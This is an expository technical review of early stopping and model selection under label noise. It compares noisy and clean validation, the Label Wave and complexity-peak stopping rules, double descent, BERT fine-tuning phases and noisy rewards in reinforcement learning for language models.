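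Toner and Storkey produced such a failure with decision trees on artificial data with three classes and 42% pair-flip noise. They made the trees progressively deeper so that the trees could fit more detail. The depth with the highest noisy accuracy had a clean accuracy 18% lower than that of the best depth. Their worst-case bound allows the chosen model to be up to 33 points worse than the best one when pair-flip noise is 40% and noisy accuracy peaks at 50%.

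When they trained a neural network on the same data as the trees, its clean and noisy accuracy peaked almost together. The formula would explain this if every kind of mistake became rarer until the same epoch and more common afterwards, because both accuracies would then peak at that epoch, whatever the penalties are. Toner and Storkey tested this on the digits 0, 1 and 2 from MNIST, with 45% of the labels wrong and one wrong label twice as likely as the other. One kind of mistake was rarest at epoch 5 and the other at epoch 6. In a similar test with five CIFAR classes, the different kinds of mistake were also rarest at nearby epochs.

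This pattern has been observed in only a few networks and is not guaranteed. Pair-flip noise could plausibly break it, because memorisation mainly adds mistakes towards the paired class. If, at 40% noise, these mistakes rise by two points while other mistakes fall by one, clean accuracy drops by one point but noisy accuracy rises by 0.2. The noisy peak would then come after the clean peak. Even without this delay, each point of clean accuracy lost to the paired class lowers noisy accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the decline is hard to see in a small held-out set.

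### Mistakes that the network learns from annotators

All these arguments hold only if the true label is the most likely one for every kind of input, a condition Toner and Storkey call class-preserving noise. A low overall noise rate doesn't ensure this. Suppose 5% of examples are in clusters of similar images that annotators give the same wrong label 70% of the time and the right label 30% of the time. A network that learns the annotators' mistake gains 0.05 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 2 points, of accuracy on the noisy labels but loses 5 points on the true labels. A larger held-out set would make the rule more likely to choose this network over one that predicts the true labels.

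The clusters of human errors that Lim and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 show that networks learn some mistakes in this way. *AlleNoise* (2024), a text classification benchmark with real labelling errors, proposes measuring this by taking the held-out examples with wrong labels and calculating the share for which the model predicts that same label. Since the model never trained on these examples, a high share means it has learned the errors as a pattern. The calculation requires the true classes, so it is useful for research but can't serve as a stopping rule.

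Toner and Storkey raised the noise rate step by step to test what happens when the noise stops being class-preserving. That limit was 90% for symmetric noise on Fashion-MNIST and 33% for asymmetric noise on MNIST. Up to the limit, using noisy held-out labels to decide when to stop training gave nearly the same test accuracy as using clean ones. Beyond it, the results diverged immediately.

Their work also leaves out examples that belong to none of the classes, which are common in RVL-CDIP.

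### Clean and noisy validation compared

In their main experiments, Toner and Storkey held out 15% of the data for validation and stopped training when accuracy had not improved for ten epochs. They tested cross-entropy and five alternatives that other researchers had used against label noise on ten noisy datasets. The table gives some of the test accuracies for cross-entropy. In the last row, half of the images in each class, selected by their appearance, have a different pattern of label noise from the rest.

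| Dataset and noise | Noisy validation | Clean validation | No early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, symmetric | 88.43 | 88.34 | 34.18 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 59.46 | 63.70 | 37.23 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 51.86 | 51.31 | 38.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST, asymmetric | 72.76 | 74.24 | 68.61 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 83.59 | 83.59 | 84.49 |
| MNIST, varying with the image | 97.41 | 97.45 | 92.79 |

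Toner and Storkey report that noisy validation matched or beat clean validation in 93% of the 60 settings. This figure is generous, because it counts a match whenever the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages overlap, and each average comes from only three runs. For one loss function on a set of handwritten characters, noisy validation averaged 53.9% and clean validation 75.1%, but the ranges overlap because the standard deviation for noisy validation was 28 points. Most of the differences are much smaller, so the overall conclusion probably holds, but the biggest gap in the table is 4 points and occurs under symmetric noise, where the theory is strongest.

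Early stopping with a noisy validation set beat training to the end in only 75% of the settings. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, training to the end gave better results with all six loss functions, by up to 10 points. It also beat early stopping with a clean validation set there in every case, so wrong labels in the held-out set can't be the main reason early stopping did worse. The patience of ten epochs evidently ended some runs too soon.

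Nobody can run this comparison on a real dataset without a clean test set. Where some clean labels exist, Ma and colleagues, in their benchmark of medical images, recommend reporting three numbers: the best test accuracy, the average test accuracy over the last few epochs, and the test accuracy at the epoch with the highest noisy validation accuracy. The difference between the first and the third is the test accuracy lost by choosing the epoch with noisy labels.

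### Images with several labels

Accuracy isn't the natural measure when an image can have several correct labels. A satellite image may show pasture, forest and a river, but its annotator may have labeled only the forest. Training usually treats missing labels as "no", so most label errors are classes that are present but marked absent.

*Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning* (Liu, Perantoni and colleagues, 2025) uses a patience rule for this case, tracking mean average precision on noisy held-out images. For each class, average precision measures how well the network's confidence ranks images that have the label above those that don't, and the rule averages this over all classes. To reduce fluctuations, it evaluates an averaged "teacher" copy of the network, as AIO2 does. When the score stops improving, training continues, and the method starts correcting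 missing labels using the network's own predictions.

If annotators pick one of the correct labels at random, the network can't predict which ones are missing. When a share β of a class's true labels is missing in this way, the noisy average precision is roughly (1 − β) times the clean value, so both peak at the same point in training. With 65% of the labels missing, a clean score of 60% would appear as 21%.

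The relation changes when annotators always name the largest land type in the image. The network can learn this habit and ignore smaller areas. Its noisy score is then about 1/(1 − β) times its clean score. Liu and colleagues argue that the two scores still peak together near the end of early learning, but they assume in their proof that the factor relating the scores is constant. They also say that this factor changes as the network moves from learning the land types to learning the annotators' habit. During that transition, the noisy score could keep rising after the clean one has peaked.

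They tested the rule's timing on about 549,000 pairs of radar and optical satellite images in 19 classes, with an average of 2.9 true labels per image. The rule started correcting labels after about 17 epochs. The table gives mean average precision on clean test labels, as a percentage.

| Start of label correction | One random label per image | Label of the largest area |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the rule, about epoch 17 | 68.18 | 60.22 |
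| Epoch 10 | 65.78 | 57.16 |
| Epoch 20 | 65.87 | 59.35 |
| Epoch 30 | 63.18 | 58.62 |

The rule did best with both kinds of labels. With random labels, however, starting at epoch 20, only about three epochs after the rule's choice, lowered the result by 2.3 points, which suggests that the gain is partly luck or depends on very exact timing. On another measure, the F1 score, starting at epoch 20 was slightly better than the rule's choice when the label named the largest area.

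### Stopping rules tested on the same runs

Baygorrea and Gomes compared several kinds of stopping rule on their MNIST runs. They used half of the 10,000 test images to score the rules and gave new noisy labels to images from the other half for noisy validation. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy each rule lost compared with the best epoch, averaged over ten runs with symmetric noise. Label Wave counts the training predictions that change between epochs and uses the first minimum of that count. In the table, k is the number of epochs it averages over and p is its patience.

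| Rule | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last epoch | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Plateau in training loss | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Peak of statistical complexity | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Noisy validation, 500 examples | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Noisy validation, 1,000 examples | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Noisy validation, 5,000 examples | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
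| Label Wave, k = 1, p = 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Label Wave, k = 3, p = 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Label Wave and noisy validation both stayed within about half a point of the best epoch at noise rates of 0.2 and 0.4, but the plateau in training loss came far too late.

The size of the held-out set mattered mainly at a noise rate of 0.8, as the formula for noisy accuracy predicts. Enlarging the set from 500 to 5,000 examples cut the loss from 3.8 to 0.8 points at that rate, but changed the loss by only 0.2 points at a rate of 0.4.

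Neither Label Wave with k = 1 nor noisy validation is clearly better. At a noise rate of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval is 0.4 to 2.0 points for Label Wave, 1.6 to 2.6 for noisy validation with 1,000 examples and 0.2 to 1.5 with 5,000. The noisy validation sets in this test came from spare test images, so they did not reduce the training data. The comparison therefore reflects only when each rule stops training, and it is consistent with the earlier estimate that most of Label Wave's lead in Yuan and colleagues' experiments came from training on more data.

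On clean data, every rule lost less than 2 points. Label Wave lost about half a point because it stopped training even though there was no noise to avoid.

### Label Wave's patience

In all 40 runs with noise rates from 0.2 to 0.8, Label Wave stopped at the same epoch for a given k whether its patience was 3, 5 or 10. Prediction changes reached a minimum within the first few epochs and then rose for long enough to exhaust even a patience of 10. This insensitivity to patience is an advantage over a patience counter on training accuracy, for which a slightly wrong value can mean training almost to the end.

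Without noise, there is no such rise, and the patience changed the stopping epoch in nine of the ten runs. With k = 1, the median stopping epoch was 12 for a patience of 3, 19 for 5 and 37 for 10. Accuracy was nearly flat over this period, so the three settings lost only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 points of accuracy.

### Why the complexity peak fails at high noise

Statistical complexity, a measure from physics, is high when a prediction is neither uniform nor certain. For a prediction that gives probability p_k to class k, it is the product of two quantities between 0 and 1:

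$$S = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_k p_k \ln p_k, \qquad D = \frac{C}{C-1}\sum_k\left(p_k-\frac1C\right)^2$$

S measures how spread out the prediction is, and D measures how far it is from uniform. D is zero if all classes are equally likely, and S is zero if one class is certain. With ten classes, the product peaks at about 0.25, when the top class has a probability of about 0.76 and the others share the rest evenly. The rule averages complexity over the training examples and keeps the checkpoint from the epoch where this average is highest.

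The rule assumes that complexity peaks when the network has learned the classes but not yet memorised the labels. Whether it does depends on the noise rate. Under symmetric noise, a network that has learned only the shared pattern gives the true class a probability of 1 − ρ. The formula then gives a complexity of 0.25 at ρ = 0.2, almost exactly the maximum, and 0.21 at ρ = 0.4, but only 0.10 at ρ = 0.6 and 0.01 at ρ = 0.8. At these two higher noise rates, complexity can still rise a lot as memorisation makes the network more confident, so it peaks far too late.

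The measured peaks agree with this calculation. On average, they came at epochs 3.7 and 5.7 for noise rates of 0.2 and 0.4, close to the best test accuracy. For rates of 0.6 and 0.8, they came at epochs 19.8 and 31.8, by which time the networks had memorised about half or more of the wrong labels. With clean labels, the peak came at epoch 1, before the network had finished learning.

Complexity also depends on the scale of the network's confidence. Making all predictions sharper or softer doesn't change which class the network ranks first, so accuracy and Label Wave's count stay the same. But it shifted the complexity peak by a median of 1 to 21.5 epochs, depending on the noise rate and the change in sharpness.

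This rule met the criterion that Baygorrea and Gomes had set before the main experiment. Averaged over noise rates from 0.2 to 0.8, it lost 16.3 points less than the better of the last epoch and the loss plateau, and it beat both in all 40 runs. But both baselines were very poor. Baygorrea and Gomes found that the rule was far from competitive at high noise only after they added Label Wave and noisy validation to the comparison. Beating only the last epoch is therefore a very easy test for a new stopping rule.

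### Pair-flip noise and clothing images

Baygorrea and Gomes repeated the comparison in further settings, again with ten runs for each noise rate. The losses below are in percentage points, averaged over the noise rates in each row. Noisy validation used 1,000 examples, and Label Wave used k = 1 and p = 3.

| Setting | Noise rates | Last epoch | Complexity peak | Noisy validation | Label Wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
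| MNIST, symmetric | 0.2–0.8 | 40.3 | 22.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The same, with stochastic gradient descent | 0.2–0.8 | 39.8 | 25.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, symmetric | 0.2–0.8 | 35.7 | 18.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, pair-flip | 0.1–0.4 | 18.2 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pair-flip | 0.2 and 0.4 | 20.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Noisy validation worked under pair-flip noise, where the theory gives only weak guarantees. This supports Toner and Storkey's finding that neural networks usually avoid the worst case. On Fashion-MNIST, its loss was higher under pair-flip noise than under symmetric noise, even though the noise rates were lower. Label Wave had a similar loss, so the wrong held-out labels may not be the only cause.

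The complexity rule did better with pair-flip noise than with symmetric noise, even though its peak came within the first two epochs, before the networks had finished learning. With pair-flip noise, stopping too early did less harm than stopping too late.

All of these networks were small multilayer perceptrons. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are easy datasets, and such a network learns their classes within a few epochs. The wrong labels depended only on the true class, and human errors could mislead noisy validation in ways that this test cannot detect. Baygorrea and Gomes also reimplemented Label Wave from its published description, so their results may differ slightly from the original program's.

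The settings are another reason for caution, since longer averaging made Label Wave much less accurate at 80% noise. Baygorrea and Gomes compared 16 candidate rules that use neither clean labels nor held-out data. To choose among them fairly, they ranked the rules on five of the ten runs at each noise rate, then tested the winner on the other five. The winner, Label Wave with k = 1 and p = 3, lost an average of 0.5 points in the second set, compared with 0.8 for noisy validation with 1,000 examples. But the ranking used clean labels, which a person with only noisy data wouldn't have, and Baygorrea and Gomes did not test whether noisy labels would have led to the same choice.

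## When the turn is absent, late or repeated

Stopping rules rely on test accuracy reaching a single peak and then declining. In some networks trained on wrong labels, it never declines. In others, it falls and then rises again, sometimes above its first peak, in which case stopping near that peak produces a less accurate model than further training would.

### Networks that do best after fitting every random label

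Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images. The 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs had correct labels. The other 1,400 were automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random, so a network could fit those labels only by memorising them. The researchers measured test error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs, and tracked how many of the automobile labels each network had fitted.

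The study compared several kinds of network at three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 weights per training image. Nearly every combination ran about 30 times for 1,500 epochs, with squared loss, a constant learning rate and no data augmentation. In a two-layer convolutional network, and in one that trained only its output layer, test error eventually rose as the network fitted the automobiles. The larger networks with four or more layers reached their lowest test error after fitting every random label, and their error hardly rose afterwards.

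Automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so memorising their labels might not affect predictions on the test images. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore replaced the automobiles with 1,400 more cats and dogs, again with random labels. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks still had their lowest average test error after fitting all of these labels. Their test error then rose less than that of the shallow networks, although some still finished visibly above their best result. When trained with cross-entropy, data augmentation and a falling learning rate, all five architectures stayed close to their best test error until training ended, after 900 to 2,000 epochs.

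With two classes, about half of the random labels are correct by chance, so only about 700 of the 7,000 labels were wrong in the version without automobiles, a noise rate of 10%. Even this much noise can do visible harm. If a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training image had a test error of 20% with clean labels, flipping a tenth of the labels at random would raise its error to 26%. The deep networks evidently confined the effect of a memorised label much better than such a classifier would.

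### When a kernel should train to the end

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also found a model in which they could prove that stopping early doesn't help. It uses a fixed kernel, as in the earlier derivation of learning speeds. The labels follow a linear rule, except for a fraction ε that are random. With many examples and many input dimensions d, the kernel matrix behaves like

$$H = \mu_1^2 S + \mu_\star^2 I, \qquad S_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{d}$$

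The first term carries what the model learns from one example over to similar ones. The second term, in which I is the identity matrix, lets the model fit each example separately without changing its predictions on new ones. The worked example with the fixed kernel had a term of the same kind.

By the end of training the model has fitted every label, using both terms. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s, the first term supplies a share

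$$\frac{s}{s+b}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2}$$

and only this share influences predictions on new examples. A larger b therefore limits the damage from memorised labels. It has the same effect on predictions as ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights. The best value depends only on the fraction of random labels:

$$b_c = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

The threshold b_c is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random, 1.45 at 20% and 3.36 at 40%. If b is at least b_c, the kernel limits the effect of the noise enough that test error falls until the model has fitted all the training data. If b is smaller, test error eventually rises, so stopping early helps.

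The paper describes each kernel by an angle whose tangent is μ₁/μ⋆. At an angle of π/5, b = 1.89, so stopping early helps only when the random fraction exceeds about 0.263 (a noise rate of 13%). Above that threshold, the levels marked on the paper's map of gains from ideal stopping run from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. The number of training examples changes the size of the gain but not the threshold.

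These small gains apply to that kernel when the model's outputs start at zero. With other combinations of kernel, sample size and initial weights, the same theory and its simulations show a substantial late rise in test error.

A model whose test error never rises during training isn't necessarily a good one. If b is above b_c, test error falls throughout training but ends higher than it would with b = b_c. Training the kernel with b = b_c to the end gives the lowest test error of any combination of kernel and stopping time that the theory covers. Similarly, in experiments with standard kernels on CIFAR-10 images, some kernels needed early stopping and others didn't, and their final errors differed substantially.

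Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open whether deep networks learn something equivalent to this favourable kernel. For the shallow networks discussed earlier, theories that model how features change during training predict that fitting the noise eventually does harm.

### Why other experiments show large declines

The declines in other experiments were far larger. At 20% symmetric noise, test accuracy in Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs ended about 12 points below its peak. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-110 in the AutoTSP experiments ended 10 points below its peak. Chen and colleagues' Wide ResNet, also on CIFAR-10, ended 7 points below the checkpoint chosen with noisy labels.

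Architecture can explain part of the difference. The MNIST networks had only two hidden layers, and shallow networks also got worse in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiments. But one of the architectures that kept its accuracy in those experiments was also a Wide ResNet, so depth and width can't be the whole explanation. The loss function probably isn't the cause, because squared loss and cross-entropy gave similar results. Changing the optimiser, learning rate and batch size altered the gap between the best and final test error, but the gap remained smaller in large, deep networks.

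The noise rate is a stronger candidate. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová varied the random fraction up to 80%, but only with automobiles. They tested mislabelled cats and dogs only at a true noise rate of about 10%, half the lowest rate in the comparison above.

All of their image tasks also had only two classes. Cats and dogs are hard to tell apart at 32 by 32 pixels, so a network may still be learning useful features while it memorises wrong labels, and those features could offset the harm. Networks trained on MNIST learn nearly all they can about the digits within five epochs, so they have little further gain to offset it. No experiment here separates the effect of the number of classes from the effect of the task's difficulty.

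Training length may matter too. The main cat and dog runs lasted 1,500 epochs, while the MNIST networks and ResNet-110 trained for 200. If test error rises only temporarily, a shorter run can end before the error falls again.

### A second fall in test error

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks for much longer, up to 4,000 epochs. They used ResNet-18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric label noise. In the narrowest networks, which could not fit the training set, test error fell throughout. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit it, test error fell and then rose. In wide networks it fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. This peak came at about the time the network first fitted nearly all its training labels.

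To explain the pattern, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. This number grows with longer training. They hypothesize that test error peaks when the effective complexity is close to the size of the training set. At that point the model can fit all the labels in essentially only one way, and fitting the wrong labels disrupts its predictions everywhere. A model with more capacity can fit the same labels in many ways, and training can find one in which the wrong labels do less damage to its predictions.

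Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, propose a different cause. Different parts of a model learn at different speeds, and each part has its own best stopping time. For linear regression with far more examples than features, they prove that the test error is close to a constant plus a sum of U-shaped curves, one for each feature. With small steps, each curve has the form

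$$U(t) = A\,e^{-2\lambda t} + v\,\big(1-e^{-\lambda t}\big)^2$$

The first term is the signal the model has not yet learned, and the second is the noise it has fitted. The speed λ depends on the feature's variance and the step size.

Suppose that there are two features with A = 1 and v = 0.5, one with speed 1 and the other with speed 0.001.

| Time t | Error from the fast feature | Error from the slow feature | Total |
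|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 94 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 1,100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| End | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The total error first rises because the model is fitting noise in the fast feature while it has learned almost nothing from the slow one. It falls again once the signal learned from the slow feature outweighs that noise. If the error is checked once per unit of time, it does not drop below its value at t = 1 until t = 94. Early stopping with any patience up to 90 therefore ends training before then and returns the model saved at t = 1, which has an error of 1.33, although further training would have reduced the error to 0.83.

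If both features had a speed of 1, the error would have a single minimum of 0.67 at t = 1.1. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that their linear model does best only when the step sizes make all the minima occur at the same time. They also tested a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise. The later layers of both networks learned faster than the earlier ones. Giving the later layers a smaller learning rate removed the double descent, and in the five-layer network it also lowered the best test error. This is fairly strong evidence that unequal speeds contribute to double descent. It also weakens the view that double descent must occur whenever a network gains enough capacity to fit its training set.

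### Which minimum is lower

Whether waiting for the second fall in test error is worthwhile depends on the noise rate. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks of several widths on CIFAR-10, with noise rates from 0 to 10% and ten runs per setting. They found no double descent below a noise rate of about 2.5%. Above that rate, test error fell a second time in the wider networks. The second minimum was lower than the first at intermediate noise rates, but higher at the highest rates.

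This agrees with a simplified model that Stephenson and Lee solved exactly, in which some features are informative but slow to learn and the noise affects only the fast ones. This assumption about the noise is unusual, because random label errors would normally affect both fast and slow features. But they also tested the role of slow features in real networks. Removing certain features from the images eliminated the double descent and reduced accuracy, as one would expect if those features were both slow and useful. Changing the training dynamics also eliminated the double descent, with accuracy equal to or better than that of ordinary training.

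The boundary falls at slightly different noise rates in other experiments. Toner and Storkey find that the second peak in test accuracy can be higher than the first at a noise rate of around 5%, and recommend a long patience when noise is low. Nakkiran and colleagues report a case at 10% noise in which the model did better at the end of training than at the first minimum. These experiments used different optimisers and training schedules, so no single noise rate can serve as a general cutoff.

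Stopping early is therefore most likely to reduce accuracy when label noise is low. Label Wave's signal is also weakest then, and the rule is not designed to wait for a second fall.

Network width also affects whether test error falls a second time. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise showed a second fall only above a certain width. Narrower ones did not recover within 4,000 epochs. A user can't easily tell from the rising part of the curve whether a given network is wide enough.

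*Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing* (2021) reports double descent only when the evaluation labels are noisy too. This is hard to reconcile with Nakkiran and colleagues' results, most of which they measured on clean labels, and with the formula for noisy accuracy under symmetric noise. The paper also reports, more plausibly, that a high learning rate can hide double descent without suppressing it. If the error rises and falls again between two measurements, the recorded curve shows a steady decline.

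### Benign overfitting

Benign overfitting means that a model generalises well even though it has fitted its training data perfectly, including the wrong labels, as in the worked example with the fixed kernel. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová point out that such a model may have generalised even better earlier in the run, so training to the end isn't necessarily best.

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026), Kubo, Uda and Iida looked for the conditions under which overfitting becomes benign. They trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% noise and a very small learning rate. In the largest, with six hidden layers, test loss fell for about 100 epochs, rose until about epoch 7,000 and then fell again until training ended at epoch 100,000. Early stopping with any ordinary patience setting would have ended training before the second fall. The two smaller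 networks trained for a million epochs without a second fall.

All three networks eventually fitted correct and wrong labels about equally well, so fitting both is not enough to make overfitting benign. Kubo and colleagues compared the average activations for correctly labelled and mislabelled images of the same class, such as frogs. As the networks learned the wrong labels, these averages moved apart, mostly in the later layers. This separation could let a network give a wrong answer for one frog without changing its answers for others. But the network with four hidden layers separated the two groups about as well as the largest one and still had no second fall, so separation alone cannot explain the second fall.

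The three stages describe changes in test loss, so the second fall alone doesn't show how many more images the largest network classified correctly.

### Different layers have different turning points

The unequal learning speeds that Heckel and Yilmaz observed also mean that noise affects some layers sooner than others. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* measured this in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained the whole network on noisy labels for a given number of epochs, froze the layers up to a chosen depth, then reset the remaining layers and trained them on clean labels. The resulting accuracy shows how useful the frozen layers still were.

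They tried this at the 9th and 17th layers and compared the results with the accuracy of the whole network, under symmetric, pair-flip and instance-dependent noise. At deeper layers, accuracy peaked sooner and fell more with further training. The researchers suggest this happens because the training signal enters at the output and reaches the early layers last.

A single stopping point for the whole network is then a compromise, because the last layers memorise wrong labels before the early layers finish improving. The paper's remedy is progressive early stopping, which works as follows for CIFAR-10.

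1. Train the whole network for 25 epochs and freeze the early layers.
2. Reset the last block of layers and the output layer, and train them for 7 epochs.
3. Freeze that block too, reset the output layer and train it for 5 epochs.

All three steps use the noisy labels. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent over five runs.

| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary early stopping | Progressive early stopping |
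|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| 50% symmetric | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| 45% pair-flip | 60.6 | 62.4 |
| 20% instance-dependent | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| 40% instance-dependent | 74.7 | 77.1 |

The gain was between 1.8 and 5.1 points. For pair-flip noise, it was smaller than the standard deviation between runs of ordinary early stopping, which was 5.6 points. Steps 2 and 3 also switch to the Adam optimiser with a much smaller learning rate, so some of the improvement may come from that change rather than the separate stopping times. The user still has to decide when to stop, and now has to choose three training lengths instead of one. But the researchers used the same settings for every type of noise, which suggests that the lengths needn't be exact.

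Progressive early stopping also helps further training, because a better model makes fewer mistakes when selecting correctly labeled examples. At 50% symmetric noise, training further on only the examples whose given label matched the model's prediction raised test accuracy to 87.5%.

### A long flat stretch in fine-tuned language models

A pretrained language model already represents much of what it needs for a new task, and fine-tuning adapts it with a smaller set of labelled examples. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) studied how label noise affects the fine-tuning of BERT, an early pretrained model. They trained it to find and classify names in news text after randomly changing up to half of the labels.

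BERT's training on noisy labels had three phases. Performance on both training and validation data first rose quickly, then stayed almost flat for several epochs. BERT then memorised the wrong labels, and its validation performance fell. During the flat phase it predicted the true classes of mislabelled words, and with 30% noise its validation score was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. Without added noise, validation performance never fell, however long training lasted.

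A long flat phase makes it easy to choose when to stop training. Tänzer and colleagues conclude that a fixed number of epochs can be enough, because many checkpoints are about equally good. But the phase gets shorter as the noise rate increases, so a number that works at 10% noise may be too high at 50%.

Pretraining seems to create the flat phase, since a BERT trained from random weights did not have one. The related language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa also had a flat phase. A pretrained ResNet fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 began to memorise wrong labels immediately, so pretraining alone doesn't guarantee a flat phase on other kinds of data.

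The resistance to isolated wrong labels also makes rare classes harder to learn. When Tänzer and colleagues removed most examples of one class, BERT did not predict that class at all until it had about 25 examples, and it needed about 100 to predict it with reasonable accuracy. A few correct labels for a small class can look much like noise. A checkpoint from the flat phase can therefore have a good overall score and still miss rare classes entirely.

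The flat phase may also depend on the noise being artificial. *NoiseBench* (2024) fine-tuned models on the same kind of task, with both real and simulated labelling errors. Memorisation was delayed with simulated noise, but with real noise the models began to fit the wrong labels from the start, without distinct phases. The paper calls this immediate memorisation, though the models probably learned some of the errors as patterns, as networks did with the human labels for CIFAR-10. In either case, no early checkpoint is free of the errors.

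Language models can also memorise wrong labels with almost no loss of accuracy on new examples. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on addition problems, some with wrong answers. A training example might give 7143 as the sum of 3012 and 2473. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct sum, 5485, for nearly all such problems, although they had not been trained on the correct answers. Later they memorised the wrong ones. At the end of training, they reproduced nearly all the training labels, both correct and wrong, and still solved nearly all the validation problems, so stopping early would have improved validation accuracy very little.

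*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* found the opposite order for modular arithmetic, where networks fitted the wrong labels sooner than the correct ones. The tasks and training methods differ, but the two results show that a task being arithmetic doesn't by itself determine which labels networks fit first.

### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models to reason, uses labels differently. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program rewards those that match the stored answer. In a widely used version, GRPO, each answer then receives an advantage

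$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r_k is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the stored answer is wrong and two of the model's eight answers match it. Those two get an advantage of 1.73, and the other six get −0.58, even if some of them are correct. If none of the eight matches, all the rewards are zero and the problem has no effect on that step. A wrong label therefore does harm only if the model sometimes produces it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such labels active and the others inactive.

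They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on 800 mathematics problems. They created inactive noise by replacing correct answers with text the model was unlikely to write, and active noise by replacing them with wrong answers it had written itself. The table gives the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8 before training.

| Noise rate | Inactive noise | Active noise |
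|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Active noise was worse than inactive noise at every rate, but only slightly at 50% and 70%. Differences of a point or so probably mean little, since the score for inactive noise was slightly higher at 70% than at 50%. Only 90% active noise left the model worse than before training.

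Yang and colleagues found an early stage of shared learning here too, when half the labels were wrong. They compared the model's most common answer to each problem with the true answer. At first, accuracy rose at about the same pace on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled problems lagged behind as it kept rising on the correctly labelled ones.

They continued past that point, replacing stored answers with the model's most common answer when that answer had been consistent over time and was becoming more frequent. At a noise rate of 50%, this raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9 with inactive noise and from 35.5 to 41.9 with active noise.

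Training only on low-loss examples, a standard method for noisy classification, cut the score from 35.5 to 18.1 under 50% active noise. In classification, low-loss examples are usually the correctly labelled ones. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a low loss often means that the model's answers to a problem were all correct or all wrong, so the model learns little from it. Stopping rules based on loss can't simply carry over from classification either.

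Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier reports that this kind of reinforcement learning works almost as well with wrong answers as with correct ones. They rechecked a dataset in which every stored answer was supposedly wrong and excluded 16.4% of it, mostly because the answers were correct. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. On three sets of mathematics benchmarks, its accuracy was 8.5 to 10.0% lower than after training on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

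The wrong answers came from the same base model, so many of them were probably active in Yang and colleagues' sense. Training for more than three epochs didn't improve performance further with either correct or wrong answers. Random answers were much more damaging. In pilot runs, performance collapsed by the end of the second epoch, so Zhu and Kang stopped training there. Even then, the model was 6.7 to 27.8% less accurate than before training.

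That need not contradict the milder effect of inactive noise, even though random numbers are also answers a model will rarely guess. At 90% inactive noise, a tenth of the stored answers were still correct and could guide training. When all the stored answers are random, nearly every reward goes to a wrong answer that happens to match the stored one, so the model has no shared pattern to learn first and there is no good checkpoint at which to stop.

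Human errors also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the 62% that were wrong. Five base models were 5 to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.
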